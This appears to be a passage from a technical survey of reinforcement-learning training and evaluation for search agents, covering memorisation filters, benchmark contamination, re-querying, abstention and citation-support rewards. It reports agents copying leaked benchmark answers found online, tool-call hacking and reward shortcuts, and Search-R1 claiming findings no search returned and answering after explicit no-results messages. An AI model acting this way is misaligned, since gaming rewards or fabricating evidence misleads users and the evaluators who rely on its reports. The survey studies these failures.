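A developer can also try to exclude questions that the model can answer from memory. Zheng and colleagues sampled ten closed-book answers to each candidate question from the model they were about to train, and discarded the question if any of them contained the reference answer. This is stricter than checking a single answer, but it can still let through questions whose answers the model recalls only occasionally. If the model recalls an answer with probability p in each attempt, the question passes with probability (1 − p)¹⁰. Training then makes 16 attempts at the question, and the model may recall the answer in some of them.

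| Recall per attempt | Chance of passing the filter | Chance of at least one recall in 16 rollouts |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 90% | 15% |
| 5% | 60% | 56% |
| 10% | 35% | 81% |
| 30% | 3% | 99.7% |

The last column assumes that recall is no better in training than in the filter, but it may improve. *SAAS* notes that questions that need a search at first can become answerable from memory during training, so it repeatedly compares rollouts with and without search. *Beyond Reasoning* (2026) attributes the gains from reinforcement learning on closed-book questions mainly to better recall.

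The filter also removes questions that are easy to guess. If a question has only two plausible answers and the model picks between them at random, at least one of ten attempts is right 99.9% of the time, so the filter almost always removes the question.

Shortcuts that involve a document are another matter. In the Lost Gravity question, a model that can't recall the ride's manufacturer will fail the closed-book test. But if one page mentions both the ride and its German manufacturer, the model can answer without combining two documents. *Dr. Free* (2026), which trains a model to write questions for search agents, checks for both shortcuts:

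reward = likelihood of the answer given all the evidence − highest likelihood given any shortcut

The shortcuts are having no documents and having only one of the passages. The software converts this difference into the final reward and counts only positive values.

Zheng and colleagues also removed questions whose answers change over time, such as who currently runs Apple. This avoids rewarding outdated answers but removes some of the questions where searching matters most. They did not filter the test questions in the same way. Most of their test sets are random samples from public datasets, and on the TriviaQA sample, a model without search answered 48.2% of questions correctly.

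The filter also doesn't ensure that the model uses what it finds. Ma and colleagues trained agents with several search tools and found that DeepResearcher came to rely on fewer of them as training went on. They see this as a sign of tool-call hacking, but it is weak evidence on its own because one tool may have been the best. Under their proposed remedy, the model must say after each search whether the results were helpful and cite the ones it used. The software then degrades the cited evidence and measures how much the probability of "helpful" falls. A drop from 0.9 to 0.3 would earn a reward of 0.6. This rewards the model for responding to changes in the evidence, but it tests only the model's judgment of the evidence, not its final answer.

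Training in an invented world avoids the need for a filter, because a model can't remember invented facts and has to earn its reward by reading or guessing. *PhantomEnvironments* (2026) generates articles about fictional people from templates and trains agents to answer questions about their families and friends. A program works out the correct answers from the facts used to generate the articles. *Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026) builds about 1,000 fictional worlds, each from a database of 300 to 500 rows, and has a language model write the search results. Agents trained in these worlds improved on WideSearch, which tests their ability to gather tables of facts from the web.

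### Finding the benchmark's own answers

Agents on the live web can take the opposite shortcut and find a page that contains the test question together with its answer. Han, Mankikar and colleagues (2025) studied this in *Search-Time Data Contamination*, using three search agents from Perplexity. They looked for copies of the benchmarks on Hugging Face, a site where researchers share datasets, and counted a question as contaminated if the agent retrieved such a copy.

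| Benchmark | Contaminated questions (%) |
|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam (difficult questions written by experts) | 3.4 |
| SimpleQA | 1.0 to 1.2 |
| GPQA | 1.9 to 4.2 |

In one run on Humanity's Last Exam, an agent compared its answer with the one in the dataset and chose the dataset's. On that benchmark, Sonar Deep Research was over 20 points more accurate on contaminated questions than on the rest. Contaminated questions might be easier, so Han and colleagues blocked Hugging Face and asked them again, and accuracy fell by about 15%. Contaminated questions make up only 3.4% of the benchmark, so the effect on the total score is at most about half a point.

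The detection method is crude because it only checks the web address for "huggingface" and the benchmark's name, so it misses copies on other sites. For Humanity's Last Exam, it looks for the letters "hle", which also occur in unrelated words such as "athlete". Restricting searches to pages from before each benchmark's release lowered scores on Humanity's Last Exam and SimpleQA, which suggests that pages on other sites also raise scores. The agents from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI that Han and colleagues tested almost never retrieved a Hugging Face link.

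In a follow-up, *Search-Time Contamination in Deep Research Agents*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) used a language model to detect pages that revealed the answers to medical questions. On MedMCQA, a set of questions from Indian medical entrance exams, Tongyi DeepResearch found such a page for almost a quarter of the questions. Its accuracy was 19% just before it found the page and 79% one turn later, although the researchers counted turns where it had not yet given an answer as wrong. They estimate that these leaks raise benchmark scores by up to 4%.

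Finding a leaked answer doesn't always change the result. Gemini Deep Research visited pages containing both the question and its answer for 60 of 100 questions from MedQA, another medical exam set. It answered 99 correctly with search and 97 without, so the leaks can have added very little.

An agent that copies a leaked answer from a page passes tests of whether it depends on evidence, because its answer disappears when researchers remove the page and changes when they edit it. Those tests show only that the retrieved text determined the answer. Copying could also earn rewards during training, since Zheng and colleagues trained DeepResearcher on the live web with questions from public datasets. Their filter would not catch this copying, because it checks only whether the model can answer a question before searching.

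## Discarding poor results and searching again

Even a good search engine often returns poor results for the first query. The model then has to detect this, leave those results out of its reasoning, write a better query, and stop once further searching is unlikely to help. An outcome reward doesn't score these steps separately, so training strengthens them only to the extent that they lead to correct answers.

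| Step | A way to measure it |
|---|---|
| Noticing | How much more often the model searches again when the needed passage is missing than when it is present |
| Leaving results out | Share of irrelevant passages that the model uses in its reasoning or answer |
| Writing a better query | Share of new queries that return relevant passages the model has not seen |
| Stopping | Share of answers that rest on enough evidence, and how often the model abstains when there is none |

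A re-query is a new search that follows inadequate results. Suppose the first search misses the needed passage on 100 questions, and the model re-queries on 60 of them and answers 24 of those correctly. Its re-query rate is 60%, and its success rate after re-querying is 40%. A high re-query rate alone doesn't show that the model can detect poor results, since a model that always searches three times has a rate of 100%. The success rate may also overstate how much searching again helped, because some of the 24 correct answers may come from memory.

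Shao, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Do LLM Agents Know How to Ground, Recover, and Assess?*, plot the share of rollouts that have recovered by each turn. Three experts labelled 190 rollouts, rating the results of each search as clear or unclear and as sufficient or insufficient. Language models then applied the same scheme to 28,493 rollouts. A rollout counts as recovered at the first turn where the evidence is both clear and sufficient, or where the model answers correctly. The curve therefore includes rollouts that needed no recovery because their first search succeeded, and rollouts where the model answered correctly from memory.

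### Two rollouts from Search-R1

Jin and colleagues publish a rollout for the question "Where are Teide National Park and Garajonay National Park located?" The model first searched for both parks at once. The passage they print covers only Garajonay, which is on La Gomera in the Canary Islands. The model wrote that it still needed the location of Teide and searched for that park alone. It found that Teide is on Tenerife and answered "Canary Islands, Spain". In this example, the model used a narrower query to fill a gap, but it had no misleading results to discard.

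Another question asks for the director of a film whose cast included Steve Cochran and the man who played the sheriff in the television western *Bonanza*. The first search identified the actor as Ray Teal. The model then searched for "film that starred Steve Cochran and Ray Teal" and got a passage about Cochran's career that did not mention Teal. It wrote that it still had to find the film and sent exactly the same query, which returned the same passage because the index is fixed.

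For its fourth search, the model added the director Sam Peckinpah, whom no printed passage had mentioned. The search returned a passage about Peckinpah whose printed part names neither actor, but the model wrote that it had "found out" that his *The Wild Bunch* starred both men, and answered "Sam Peckinpah". The reference answer is Louis King. The model had identified the film as missing, but its next query changed nothing, and it then treated an irrelevant passage as confirmation of a guess.

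A model can also answer correctly without recovering from a poor search. Asked whether Jed Hoyer or John William Henry II is older, the model found Henry's birth date and then searched for Hoyer's, but got the same career passage that its first search had returned. It then gave Hoyer's birth date as December 7, 1973, and answered correctly. That date does not appear in the printed part of the passage. It may be in the part that Jin and colleagues cut, or the model may have remembered it.

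### New queries and repeated ones

*Agentic Search in the Wild* (2026), an analysis of more than 14 million search requests, labels each new query as narrowing the previous one, broadening it, exploring another side of the topic, or repeating it. It also measures result overlap, the number of documents that both searches returned divided by the number that either returned. If two searches return three documents each and share two, the overlap is 2/4, or 0.5. The overlap is 1 for the repeated query about Cochran and Teal.

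Agents seem to repeat searches often. *A Picture of Agentic Search* (2026) finds that they tend to alternate between rewriting a query substantially and resubmitting an earlier one, and interprets this as trial and error. *QREF* examined 1,992 batches of queries from WebSailor, an agent for web research. About 47% of the batches contained at least one failure, such as a vague query or several near-duplicates, and 86% of rollouts contained at least one ineffective batch. Vague queries and near-duplicates often occurred together (a correlation of 0.54), perhaps because a model without a specific name to search for has few ways to vary its queries.

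*Beyond Outcome Reward* finds that rollouts with redundant or malformed searches, or with no search at all, retrieve less of the needed evidence and reach the right answer less often. Harder questions may cause both the poor searches and the wrong answers. *Diagnosing Search Behavior and Failure Modes in Long-Horizon Search Agents* controls for this by comparing agents on the same question. More repetition was still associated with a lower chance of finding the evidence, but the association was no longer statistically significant after accounting for differences between the agents. Repeating queries may therefore be partly a trait of weaker agents.

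Developers can discourage repetition with a redundancy penalty, like the one in StepSearch, or reward persistence. *ReZero* (Dao and Le, 2025) rewards the model for trying another query after a failed search, and reports 46.9% accuracy compared with 25% for its baseline. This suggests that some models give up too early, but it doesn't show that the trained model can tell when it needs to retry.

### What rising search counts mean

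After an initial dip, Search-R1's responses grew longer during training as the model searched more. Part of this growth came from the retrieved passages, which count toward response length.

Zheng and colleagues found a similar pattern in DeepResearcher. Its F1 score rose from 0.375 to about 0.55 during training, and it made more tool calls on both easy and hard questions. On questions that require four facts, the number of calls was still rising after 34 training steps. Responses also kept getting longer. Zheng and colleagues attribute this to double-checking, refinement and planning, but did not count how often the model did any of these.

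An agent can search more because it has better judgement, because it follows a fixed habit, or because it failed to find the evidence early. When agents disagreed on a question in the *Diagnosing* study, the correct ones made 14 fewer searches on average and found 54 percentage points more of the evidence. Zhao and colleagues report two versions of Search-R1 with nearly equal average scores, 45.8 with 2.11 searches per question and 46.1 with 1.72.

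*SciExplore* (2026), a benchmark of scientific research tasks, reports the opposite pattern, in which the systems that search most also score highest. But it compares whole systems, from a model that searches fewer than twice per question to dedicated research agents, so the agents' other abilities may explain the scores.

Searching more also changes the kind of mistake an agent makes. *SearchAuditor* (2026) traced the failures of eight agents. Among the agents that searched least, 29 to 33% of failures came from never retrieving the decisive evidence. Among those that searched most, only 16 to 19% did, while over half came from mishandling candidate answers or ignoring conditions in the question.

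### DeepResearcher's reported behaviours

Zheng and colleagues claim that four behaviours emerged from DeepResearcher's training, and they illustrate each with one rollout.

| Behaviour | What the published example shows |
|---|---|
| Planning | The model makes a plan for a multi-hop question, adjusts it and merges steps |
| Cross-checking | The first tool call finds the right answer, and the model checks it with further calls |
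| Reflection | The results don't quite fit the question, and the model refines its next query |
| Admitting ignorance | The model doesn't find the answer and declines to give one |

These examples show that the trained model can do these things, but not how often it does them or whether it learned them in training. DeepResearcher started from an instruction-tuned model that may already have planned and checked its work sometimes, and Zheng and colleagues give no counts from before training. In the cross-checking example, the model checks an answer that is already right, so it may simply search again whatever it finds. To show judgement, it would have to check doubtful answers more often than well-supported ones.

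Of the four behaviors, admitting ignorance is the least likely to come from the reward. DeepResearcher's reward is the F1 score of its answer, so declining to answer normally scores 0, the same as a completely wrong answer. Zheng and colleagues acknowledge that current evaluation metrics don't account for this honesty.

*Beneficial Reasoning Behaviors in Agentic Search and Effective Post-training to Obtain Them* (2025) measures the share of rollouts in which a model verifies information across sources, weighs the authority of conflicting sources, adapts its search to earlier results, or corrects an earlier mistake. Among several models tested on three benchmarks, those that showed these behaviours more often also scored higher. Stronger models may show the behaviours more often and score higher for other reasons, so the correlation doesn't show how much each behaviour helps.

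### ReSeek's judgement step

ReSeek makes the first two steps of recovery explicit. After every search, the model must write "Yes" if the results are useful or "No" if they are not. If it writes "No", the prompt requires another search and forbids an answer. Li and colleagues also describe removing rejected results from the context, so that the next action depends only on what came before those results.

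The model gains reward for each judgement that matches the correct one and loses reward for each that doesn't. To set the correct judgement automatically, a reranker, a model that scores how relevant a text is, compares the search results with the reference answer. The correct judgement is "Yes" if the score reaches 0.7 and "No" otherwise. Li and colleagues tested other ways of setting the correct judgement with the 3-billion-parameter instruct model. The averages cover the seven Search-R1 test sets and FictionalHot.

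| What sets the correct judgement | Average exact match (%) |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 25.9 |
| Whether the results contain the answer string | 30.1 |
| Qwen reranker | 31.1 |
| BGE reranker (used in ReSeek) | 31.2 |

On the same sets, Search-R1 averages 28.8%, so asking for a judgement without checking it seems to hurt performance overall. Most of the improvement comes from the simple string check (4.2 points), and the BGE reranker adds only 1.1 points more, although Li and colleagues attribute the largest gains to the rerankers.

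At 7 billion parameters, whether ReSeek outperforms Search-R1 depends on which version of Search-R1 is used. ReSeek averages 42.3% over the seven ordinary test sets, compared with 38.5% for the instruct version of Search-R1 that Li and colleagues include. They leave out the published base version, which averages 43.1%. ReSeek averages 39.6% when trained with GRPO from that same base model.

Comparing results with the final answer also penalizes useful first steps. On the *Saddle Rash* question, the first search returned only the creator's name, Loren Bouchard. ReSeek judged these results "No", then searched for "Loren Bouchard birth date". If the software had removed the rejected results, the model would have had to recall the name from memory. The second set of printed results gives the birth date of the speed skater Sylvain Bouchard, but not Loren Bouchard's. ReSeek judged them "Yes" and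 gave the right date, so it may again have answered from memory. In the Dingoes example, by contrast, ReSeek accepted results that it used only for the gunman's name.

Li and colleagues classify 40 to 50% of ReSeek's judgements as beneficial and usually fewer than 25% as harmful. A judgement counts as harmful only if the model accepts results containing the answer and still answers wrongly. Rejecting results that contain the answer counts as neutral, even though a filter can introduce this mistake.

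Their test of search limits is more persuasive. When they raised the maximum number of actions from one to four, the other methods stopped improving after two, while ReSeek kept improving. This suggests that it makes some use of the additional searches. (The appendix lists a maximum of one turn per episode, so it is unclear how much practice the model had at searching again during training.)

### Irrelevant passages and weaker search engines

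Jin and colleagues also trained Search-R1 with five passages per search instead of three. Scores on Natural Questions and TriviaQA barely changed, but those on the four multi-hop sets fell by 4 to 8 points. The additional passages may contain useful evidence, but they also add irrelevant text. This text accumulates with each search, which may explain why scores fell most on multi-hop questions. Training with five passages also became unstable later on, so the irrelevant text may not account for the whole drop.

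*SEEDS* (2026) tests filtering more directly. Its agent sees previews of the results and chooses which documents to admit to its context. The test replaced 30 to 80% of the documents that did not contain the answer with others on the same topic, and kept the rest. The agent admitted fewer than 8% of the inserted documents, and its accuracy held steady or improved. This agent was not the variant trained for the task, so a model can filter well without special training if the system lets it choose documents in a separate step.

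Training can also make models less easily distracted by irrelevant text. *Lost in the Noise* (2026) finds that models reason for longer but answer less accurately when such text resembles the question more closely. It compares an outcome reward with one that also discourages reasoning based on the distracting text. The second reward steadily reduced such reasoning and led to higher final accuracy.

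Learning to search more often does not necessarily help a model cope with a weak search engine. In Jin and colleagues' study of retrievers, the model trained with BM25 learned to search more often than the two trained with E5. When all three used BM25, it answered 28.0% of Bamboogle questions correctly, compared with 24.0% and 31.2% for the other two, and scored lowest on both GPQA and SimpleQA. This suggests that learning to search more often had not taught it to recover from poor results.

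### Knowing when to stop

Each failed search makes it less likely that the answer is there to find. *When Should AI Agents Ask?* (2026), which concerns agents that can ask a person for missing information, gives a formula for this. Let p be the initial probability that the records contain the information, and α the chance that one search finds it if they do. After k failed searches, the next one succeeds with probability:

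pα(1 − α)^k / (1 − p + p(1 − α)^k)

If p is 0.8 and α is 0.5, the first search has a 40% chance of success. After one, two, three and four failures, the next search's chance of success falls to 33%, 25%, 17% and 10%. If the penalty for each search is as much as a tenth of the reward for a right answer, a fifth search is no longer worth making. The formula assumes that each search is a fresh attempt and that the agent can tell when a search has failed. Repeating a query to a fixed index is not a fresh attempt, and irrelevant passages can make a failed search look successful.

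Agents both stop searching too early and persist with searches that aren't working. According to *DoGBench* (2026), Shao and colleagues found that search agents trained by reinforcement learning answered before they had sufficient evidence in 76.5% of rollouts. *Judged Useless, Queried Anyway* (2026) finds that agents rarely stop using a source after judging it useless. *Strategic Navigation or Stochastic Search?* (2026) finds that the best agents match people's accuracy on questions about collections of PDFs, but they rely on brute-force searching and get caught in unproductive loops.

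In the clearest test, *Search Engines Never Say No* (Chandradevan, Ghosh and Selvendran, 2026) deleted from the index the articles that answer each question and any other passage containing the answer. In one condition, the search tool returned whatever irrelevant passages remained. In the other, it returned a message that it had found no reliable results and that the index might not contain the information. The table covers 300 HotpotQA questions, with up to eight searches each.

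| Agent | Abstained, irrelevant passages (%) | Abstained, explicit message (%) | Searches, irrelevant passages | Searches, explicit message |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Search-R1 (7B) | 0.0 | 0.7 | 3.5 | 5.2 |
| Qwen3-8B | 12.3 | 97.3 | 1.4 | 4.1 |
| Qwen3-32B | 41.3 | 100.0 | 1.1 | 1.1 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 40.7 | 80.3 | 6.4 | 6.4 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 2.3 | 4.0 | 4.1 | 5.1 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 2.0 | 4.7 | 3.3 | 3.1 |

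Qwen3-8B could search again and abstain, but usually did so only when the tool returned an explicit failure message. It mainly had trouble noticing that the passages were useless. Across all the agents, 65% of the wrong answers given with irrelevant passages contained words copied from one of those passages. Sonnet 5.5 and Opus 5.5 often answered from memory instead, and even with the failure message they were right on 39% of the questions in the two datasets tested.

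Search-R1 searched again but almost never reported failure. With irrelevant passages, it gave a wrong answer to 97% of the questions, and an explicit message that nothing had been found lowered this only to 95%. The test used BM25 instead of the retriever Search-R1 was trained with, but a weaker retriever doesn't explain why the model kept answering after that message.

*EchoSpec* provides evidence that the training itself causes this. It used Search-R1's method to train a 7-billion-parameter model and tested it on questions whose evidence had been deleted. Before training, the model abstained on 47% of them. In three runs, the rate fell to between 3% and 14% within 100 steps.

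In 72% of the wrong answers that Search-R1 gave after explicit messages that a search had found nothing, its reasoning included a finding that no search had returned. In one case, the model wrote "I found out that" after four such messages in a row. The same phrase follows most searches in the rollouts that Jin and colleagues publish, even when the search found nothing new. For example, when asked which award a book had been a finalist for, the model searched and then wrote that it had "found out" that the book was a finalist for an award, which was already in the question. Training seems to have made the phrase a routine step between a search and an answer, whether or not the search succeeded.

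## Whether the retrieved documents support the answer

When Search-R1 writes that it has "found out" something that no search returned, the answer that follows may still be right. An answer is correct if it agrees with the facts, which in practice means with the reference answer. The retrieved documents support it if they contain enough to establish it. The model relied on them if different documents would have led it to a different answer. The question about the country where the roller coaster Lost Gravity was manufactured shows how each property can occur without the others:

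| What happens | Correct | Supported | Relied on |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model remembers "Germany", and its searches return only pages about the Dutch park | Yes | No | No |
| The model guesses "Switzerland", and a page it ignores wrongly says that the manufacturer, Mack Rides, is Swiss | No | Yes | No |
| The model reads that the ride is in a Dutch park and answers "the Netherlands" | No | No | Yes |
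| The model remembers "Germany", finds pages that confirm it, and would have given the same answer without them | Yes | Yes | No |
| The model finds the manufacturer, then its country, and answers from those pages | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The cases in the last two rows can produce identical documents and answers, so only a test that removes or changes the documents can distinguish them. A user who only wants to check the answer needs documents that support it, whether or not the model relied on them. But a model that relies on its memory will give a wrong answer whenever that memory is wrong.

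### People, entailment models and judges

The most trusted way to measure support is to have people read the documents. For *BrowseComp-Plus* (Chen, Ma and colleagues, 2025), 14 students spent more than 400 hours checking evidence for about 1,000 difficult questions. They had to mark the exact text that justified each clue in a question, which made it harder to approve a document at a glance. When they checked samples of one another's work, they agreed a little over 80% of the time. Human judgments are therefore imperfect, and people are far too slow to score thousands of rollouts during training.

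An entailment model, which predicts whether one text implies another, is a cheaper substitute. Zhou, Feng and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Correctness*, used one to check whether Search-R1's answers followed from its final stretch of reasoning. On HotpotQA, the model classified 46% of the answers as following from the reasoning, although 77% appeared in it word for word. The researchers read the cases by hand and found that the model often rejected good answers of only a few words, which they attribute to its training on pairs of more similar texts. They used the word-for-word check instead, but it misses paraphrases and would accept an answer that appears in the reasoning only as a rejected option.

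A model judge handles paraphrase better. One of the researchers labelled 100 examples by whether a model's reasoning took account of its search results. Claude 3.7 Sonnet agreed with 85 of these labels and Claude Sonnet 4.5 with 87. A 14-billion-parameter model trained on Claude 3.7 Sonnet's judgements agreed with 91, though the sample is too small to show that it is better than Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Model judges are also inconsistent. When Claude 3.7 Sonnet judged 3,000 examples a second time, it repeated its verdict on only 92%.

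What a judge measures depends on its instructions. In their printed prompt, Zhou and colleagues ask the judge only whether the reasoning "considers" the retrieved information, so reasoning that discusses a passage but misreads it could pass. In *DR Tulu*, Shao, Asai and colleagues (2025) used a judge to check citations in medical reports. They told it to count a source as supporting if only the title was available and the title suggested that the source was relevant, although a title usually doesn't show what a paper found.

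### Three links in a rollout

Zhou and colleagues break a rollout into links and score each one separately:

| Link | What it tests | Main check |
|---|---|---|
| Results to reasoning | Whether the reasoning after a search takes account of the results | Model judge |
| Reasoning to answer | Whether the last stretch of reasoning supports the answer | The answer appears in the reasoning |
| Reasoning to query | Whether the query follows from the reasoning before it | Entailment model or model judge |

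None of these checks compares the answer directly with the documents. If Search-R1's reasoning includes a finding that is not in the search results, and its answer repeats that finding, the answer still matches the reasoning. Only checking the reasoning against the search results can detect the problem.

The next table gives percentages on HotpotQA for agents with 7 billion parameters. A model judge scored the results and queries. DeSA is the system from *Beyond Outcome Reward*.

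| Agent | Exact match | Results to reasoning | Reasoning to answer | Reasoning to query |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Search-R1 (base) | 43.3 | 56.4 | 77.4 | 81.7 |
| Search-R1 (base) with format reward | 43.6 | 23.6 | 12.2 | 82.7 |
| ReSearch (base) | 40.6 | 58.6 | 91.2 | 80.8 |
| ReSearch (instruct) | 43.5 | 56.7 | 84.6 | 71.5 |
| DeSA | 42.4 | 16.0 | 48.5 | 25.6 |

Accuracy varies by only 3 points, while the score for using results in the reasoning ranges from 16% to 59%. Search-R1 and ReSearch write queries that follow from their reasoning, but DeSA does not on this dataset, although Zhou and colleagues conclude that all these agents do.

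The format reward barely changed Search-R1's accuracy but broke two of the links. After reading the results, the model often wrote only that it needed to find something out, and then searched again. It tended to repeat this until it reached the search limit and had to answer, so its written reasoning no longer explained the answer. The model may still have used the documents, since a model can use a passage without writing about it. The scores measure the reasoning a user can read, so they are only indirect evidence of whether the model relied on the documents.

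In one published failure, Search-R1 was asked "What was Louisa Goldman's husbands title?" Its first search returned a passage about the banker Walter Sachs, which listed his parents as Samuel Sachs and Louisa Goldman. The model wrote that there was no information about her husband and repeated the query. It then answered "partner", which was her son's position at Goldman Sachs.

### Training with the links

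To improve these scores, Zhou and colleagues developed VERITAS, which adds two of the links to Search-R1's reward:

reward = exact match + 0.05 × results-to-reasoning score + 0.02 × reasoning-to-answer score

The reward left out the link to queries because Search-R1 already did well on it. A 14-billion-parameter judge scored the use of search results, since calling a large judge for every rollout would have been too slow and expensive. Training used only the exact-match reward for the first pass through the data, then gradually raised the weights of the other rewards over half a pass.

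The table shows average percentages over the seven Search-R1 test sets, all for the 7-billion-parameter base model.

| Reward | Exact match | Results to reasoning | Reasoning to answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact match (Search-R1) | 43.1 | 60.8 | 80.8 |
| With results-to-reasoning score | 44.7 | 69.7 | 86.9 |
| With reasoning-to-answer score | 43.9 | 65.2 | 86.5 |
| With both | 44.5 | 69.3 | 87.0 |

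Rewarding the use of results improved the link from reasoning to answer as much as rewarding that link directly did. How much the use of results itself improved is less certain, because the same judge supplied the reward and scored the trained models. Zhou and colleagues used a separate judge only for their survey of existing agents. The improvement was also uneven, and on 2WikiMultihopQA the score rose only from 34.9% to 35.4%.

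The 1.6-point gain in accuracy is small, and it is less than the gap that appeared when other researchers retrained Search-R1. Three runs with the results-to-reasoning reward averaged 44.2%, 44.6% and 44.5%, so the method is stable.

### Evidence and citations on a fixed collection

BrowseComp-Plus lets researchers compare support and accuracy across agents. Chen and colleagues built it from BrowseComp, which provides questions and answers but no sources. They gave OpenAI's o3 each question with its answer and had it search for pages that proved every clue. Annotators checked these pages, replaced inadequate ones where they could, and discarded questions they could not fully document. This left 830 questions, with an average of 6.1 evidence documents each. The full collection has 100,195 documents, including many that look relevant but don't help answer the questions.

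The annotators separately labelled documents that contain the final answer, even if the answer doesn't appear as text. For example, if the question asks how many papers someone has published, a page that lists seven papers contains the answer, but a search for the answer string would miss it if the number 7 isn't on the page.

The next table shows results with the strongest retriever tested. Evidence recall is the share of labelled evidence that the agent retrieved at any point. Citation precision is the share of cited documents that are labelled evidence, and citation recall is the share of labelled evidence that the answer cites.

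| Agent | Accuracy (%) | Evidence recall (%) | Citation precision (%) | Citation recall (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 70.1 | 79.0 | 83.4 | 62.3 |
| o3 | 63.5 | 73.2 | 91.8 | 56.2 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 36.1 | 50.8 | 58.9 | 42.6 |
| GPT-4.1 | 35.4 | 36.9 | 58.5 | 28.2 |
| Qwen3-32B | 10.4 | 7.8 | 20.0 | 6.6 |
| Search-R1 (32B) | 10.4 | 10.2 | No citations | No citations |

These models are from 2025 and current ones are much stronger, but the relations between the columns are still informative. Agents that find more evidence are generally right more often. However, Opus 4 and GPT-4.1 were almost equally accurate, even though Opus 4 retrieved 14 percentage points more of the evidence and cited correspondingly more of it. GPT-5 was more accurate than o3, but a larger share of its citations were to documents that were not evidence. Qwen3-32B included citations in 90% of its answers, but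 only a fifth of those citations were to labelled evidence.

A citation counts as precise if the document is on the list for that question, even if it doesn't support the sentence that cites it. A supporting page counts as a mistake if no annotator labelled it. Missing labels are likely to matter more with a larger collection, such as the 553 million web documents that *CORE* (2026) uses for the same questions. The judge of the final answers has also changed. Chen and colleagues used GPT-4.1, while *Self-Evolving Search Index* (2026) gives Qwen3-32B as the official judge, so scores from different papers may not be comparable.

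Most of the errors came from failing to find evidence. When Chen and colleagues gave GPT-4.1 all the labelled documents, it answered 93.5% of the questions correctly. Qwen3-32B answered 83.3% correctly with the documents, compared with 10.4% when it had to search. Search-R1 made fewer than two searches per question, far too few for questions of this kind. Outcome rewards have not closed the gap for small models. In *CAFE* (2026), a 7-billion-parameter agent scored 5.3% exact match on BrowseComp-Plus after imitation training and 6.8% after further training with GRPO.

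### Checking a chain of cited facts

BrowseComp-Plus needs people to label the evidence in advance. Zhang, Lv and colleagues (2026), in *Chaining the Evidence*, propose citation-aware rubric rewards (CaRR), which check the support for an answer without such labels. (A rubric is a written criterion for scoring a response.) Before training, a language model breaks each question into statements of one fact each, with placeholders for everything the agent has to discover. For the Lost Gravity question, these could be:

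- X manufactured Lost Gravity.
- X is a company from Y.

Y is the answer. When the agent has finished, a judge model looks for the names that its response gives for X and Y, and a statement with a missing name earns nothing. The software then collects the text that the agent saw on the pages it cites, up to a limit of 20 addresses. The judge decides whether this text fully supports each completed statement, such as "Mack Rides is a company from Germany". Finally, the software starts from the answer and follows supported statements from one name to the next. Only statements that it reaches this way count:

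support score = supported statements connected to the answer / all statements

If the agent cites a page for each statement, its score is 1. If it cites only the page about the ride, that page supports the first statement, but no cited page connects Mack Rides to Germany, so the score is 0 rather than 0.5.

The names don't have to be the right ones, only the ones that the cited pages support. The reference answer enters through the complete reward:

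reward = 0.7 × correct + 0.3 × correct × (support score / highest support score in the group)

Here correct is 1 or 0, so the reward is 0 for a wrong answer and between 0.7 and 1 for a right one. GRPO's normalization can magnify differences within this small range, just as it magnifies a small penalty for searching. When every rollout on a question is correct, only differences in support determine which ones training reinforces.

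Zhang and colleagues first trained two Qwen3 models to imitate a stronger agent, then trained them further using either GRPO on the outcome alone or GRPO with CaRR. The table shows average accuracy on BrowseComp, its Chinese counterpart, xBench-DeepSearch and GAIA. Reinforcement learning used contexts of up to 64,000 tokens, so the 128,000-token columns show how well an agent uses a longer context than it had in that training.

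| Training | 4B, 64,000 tokens | 4B, 128,000 tokens | 30B, 64,000 tokens | 30B, 128,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | 22.8 | 30.3 | 29.3 | 37.6 |
| Then GRPO, outcome only | 27.8 | 28.7 | 35.6 | 37.0 |
| Then GRPO with CaRR | 32.8 | 36.6 | 38.2 | 43.0 |

With the longer context, both models did slightly worse after training with the outcome reward than after imitation alone. Zhang and colleagues think the models learned from this reward to take shortcuts that work within the training limit but fail on questions that need more checking. The number of tool calls fits this explanation, since it kept falling late in training with the outcome reward and kept rising with CaRR.

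One published question is about who took over a scenic road in the early 1970s. Its clues start with a charity that supports three hospitals and lead to the road through a city with stone buildings and that city's bus station. The agent trained on outcomes worked from the last few clues and gave the correct answer, the St. Lawrence Parks Commission. It cited a page that confirmed the transfer, but it never identified the city, though it considered Ottawa and St. Paul. The agent trained with CaRR identified the city as Kingston, Ontario, and gave sources for every step. It took 41 rounds, compared with 21 for the agent trained on outcomes.

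On BrowseComp questions with about ten facts each, the 30-billion-parameter agent trained by imitation supported and connected 4.5 facts on average. Training with outcome rewards lowered this to 4.0, while training with CaRR raised it to 5.2. Even the best agent therefore left about half the facts without cited support.

### Scoring long reports

CaRR works because the question lists the facts that the answer must satisfy. A request for a report on a medical treatment contains no such list and has no single right answer. Shao and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter agent, DR Tulu, to write reports of this kind. Each report's main score comes from a set of weighted criteria:

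score = sum of (weight × how well the report meets the criterion) / sum of the positive weights

A judge gives 0, 0.5 or 1 for each criterion, and a criterion that describes a fault has a negative weight. Suppose the criteria are two desirable features, each with a weight of 1, and one fault with a weight of −1. If a report has one feature fully, the other partly, and also has the fault, its score is (1 + 0.5 − 1) / 2 = 0.25.

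Before training, the software runs a search on each question and has a language model write criteria from the results. A model without search tends to write vague criteria, such as "discuss benchmarks", which a report can satisfy with a passing mention. Of the criteria written without search, 22% specified what the report should say, compared with 56% of those written after a search.

A language model adds more criteria during training. At each step, it compares eight reports on the same question, along with the searches behind them, and describes what separates the better from the worse. New criteria can reward a useful fact that one of the agent's searches found, or penalize a new trick for raising the score. The software drops any added criterion on which all eight reports score the same, since it can't affect the update, and keeps at most the five whose scores vary most. Without the added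 criteria, average benchmark scores were up to 2 points lower.

A separate reward covers citations. The judge checks each claim for support (1, 0.5 or 0) and for whether the cited text is relevant (1 or 0), and the software combines the two as a harmonic mean. An uncited claim gets 0 if it needed a source and 1 otherwise. The citation reward is:

0.6 × average over claims + 0.4 × share of citations that point to a real search result

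Suppose a report makes three claims. One has full support and scores 1, one has partial support from a relevant source and scores 0.67, and one lacks a source it needs and scores 0. If all the citations are real, the reward is 0.73. A report whose citations were all real but irrelevant would still get 0.4 if every claim had one.

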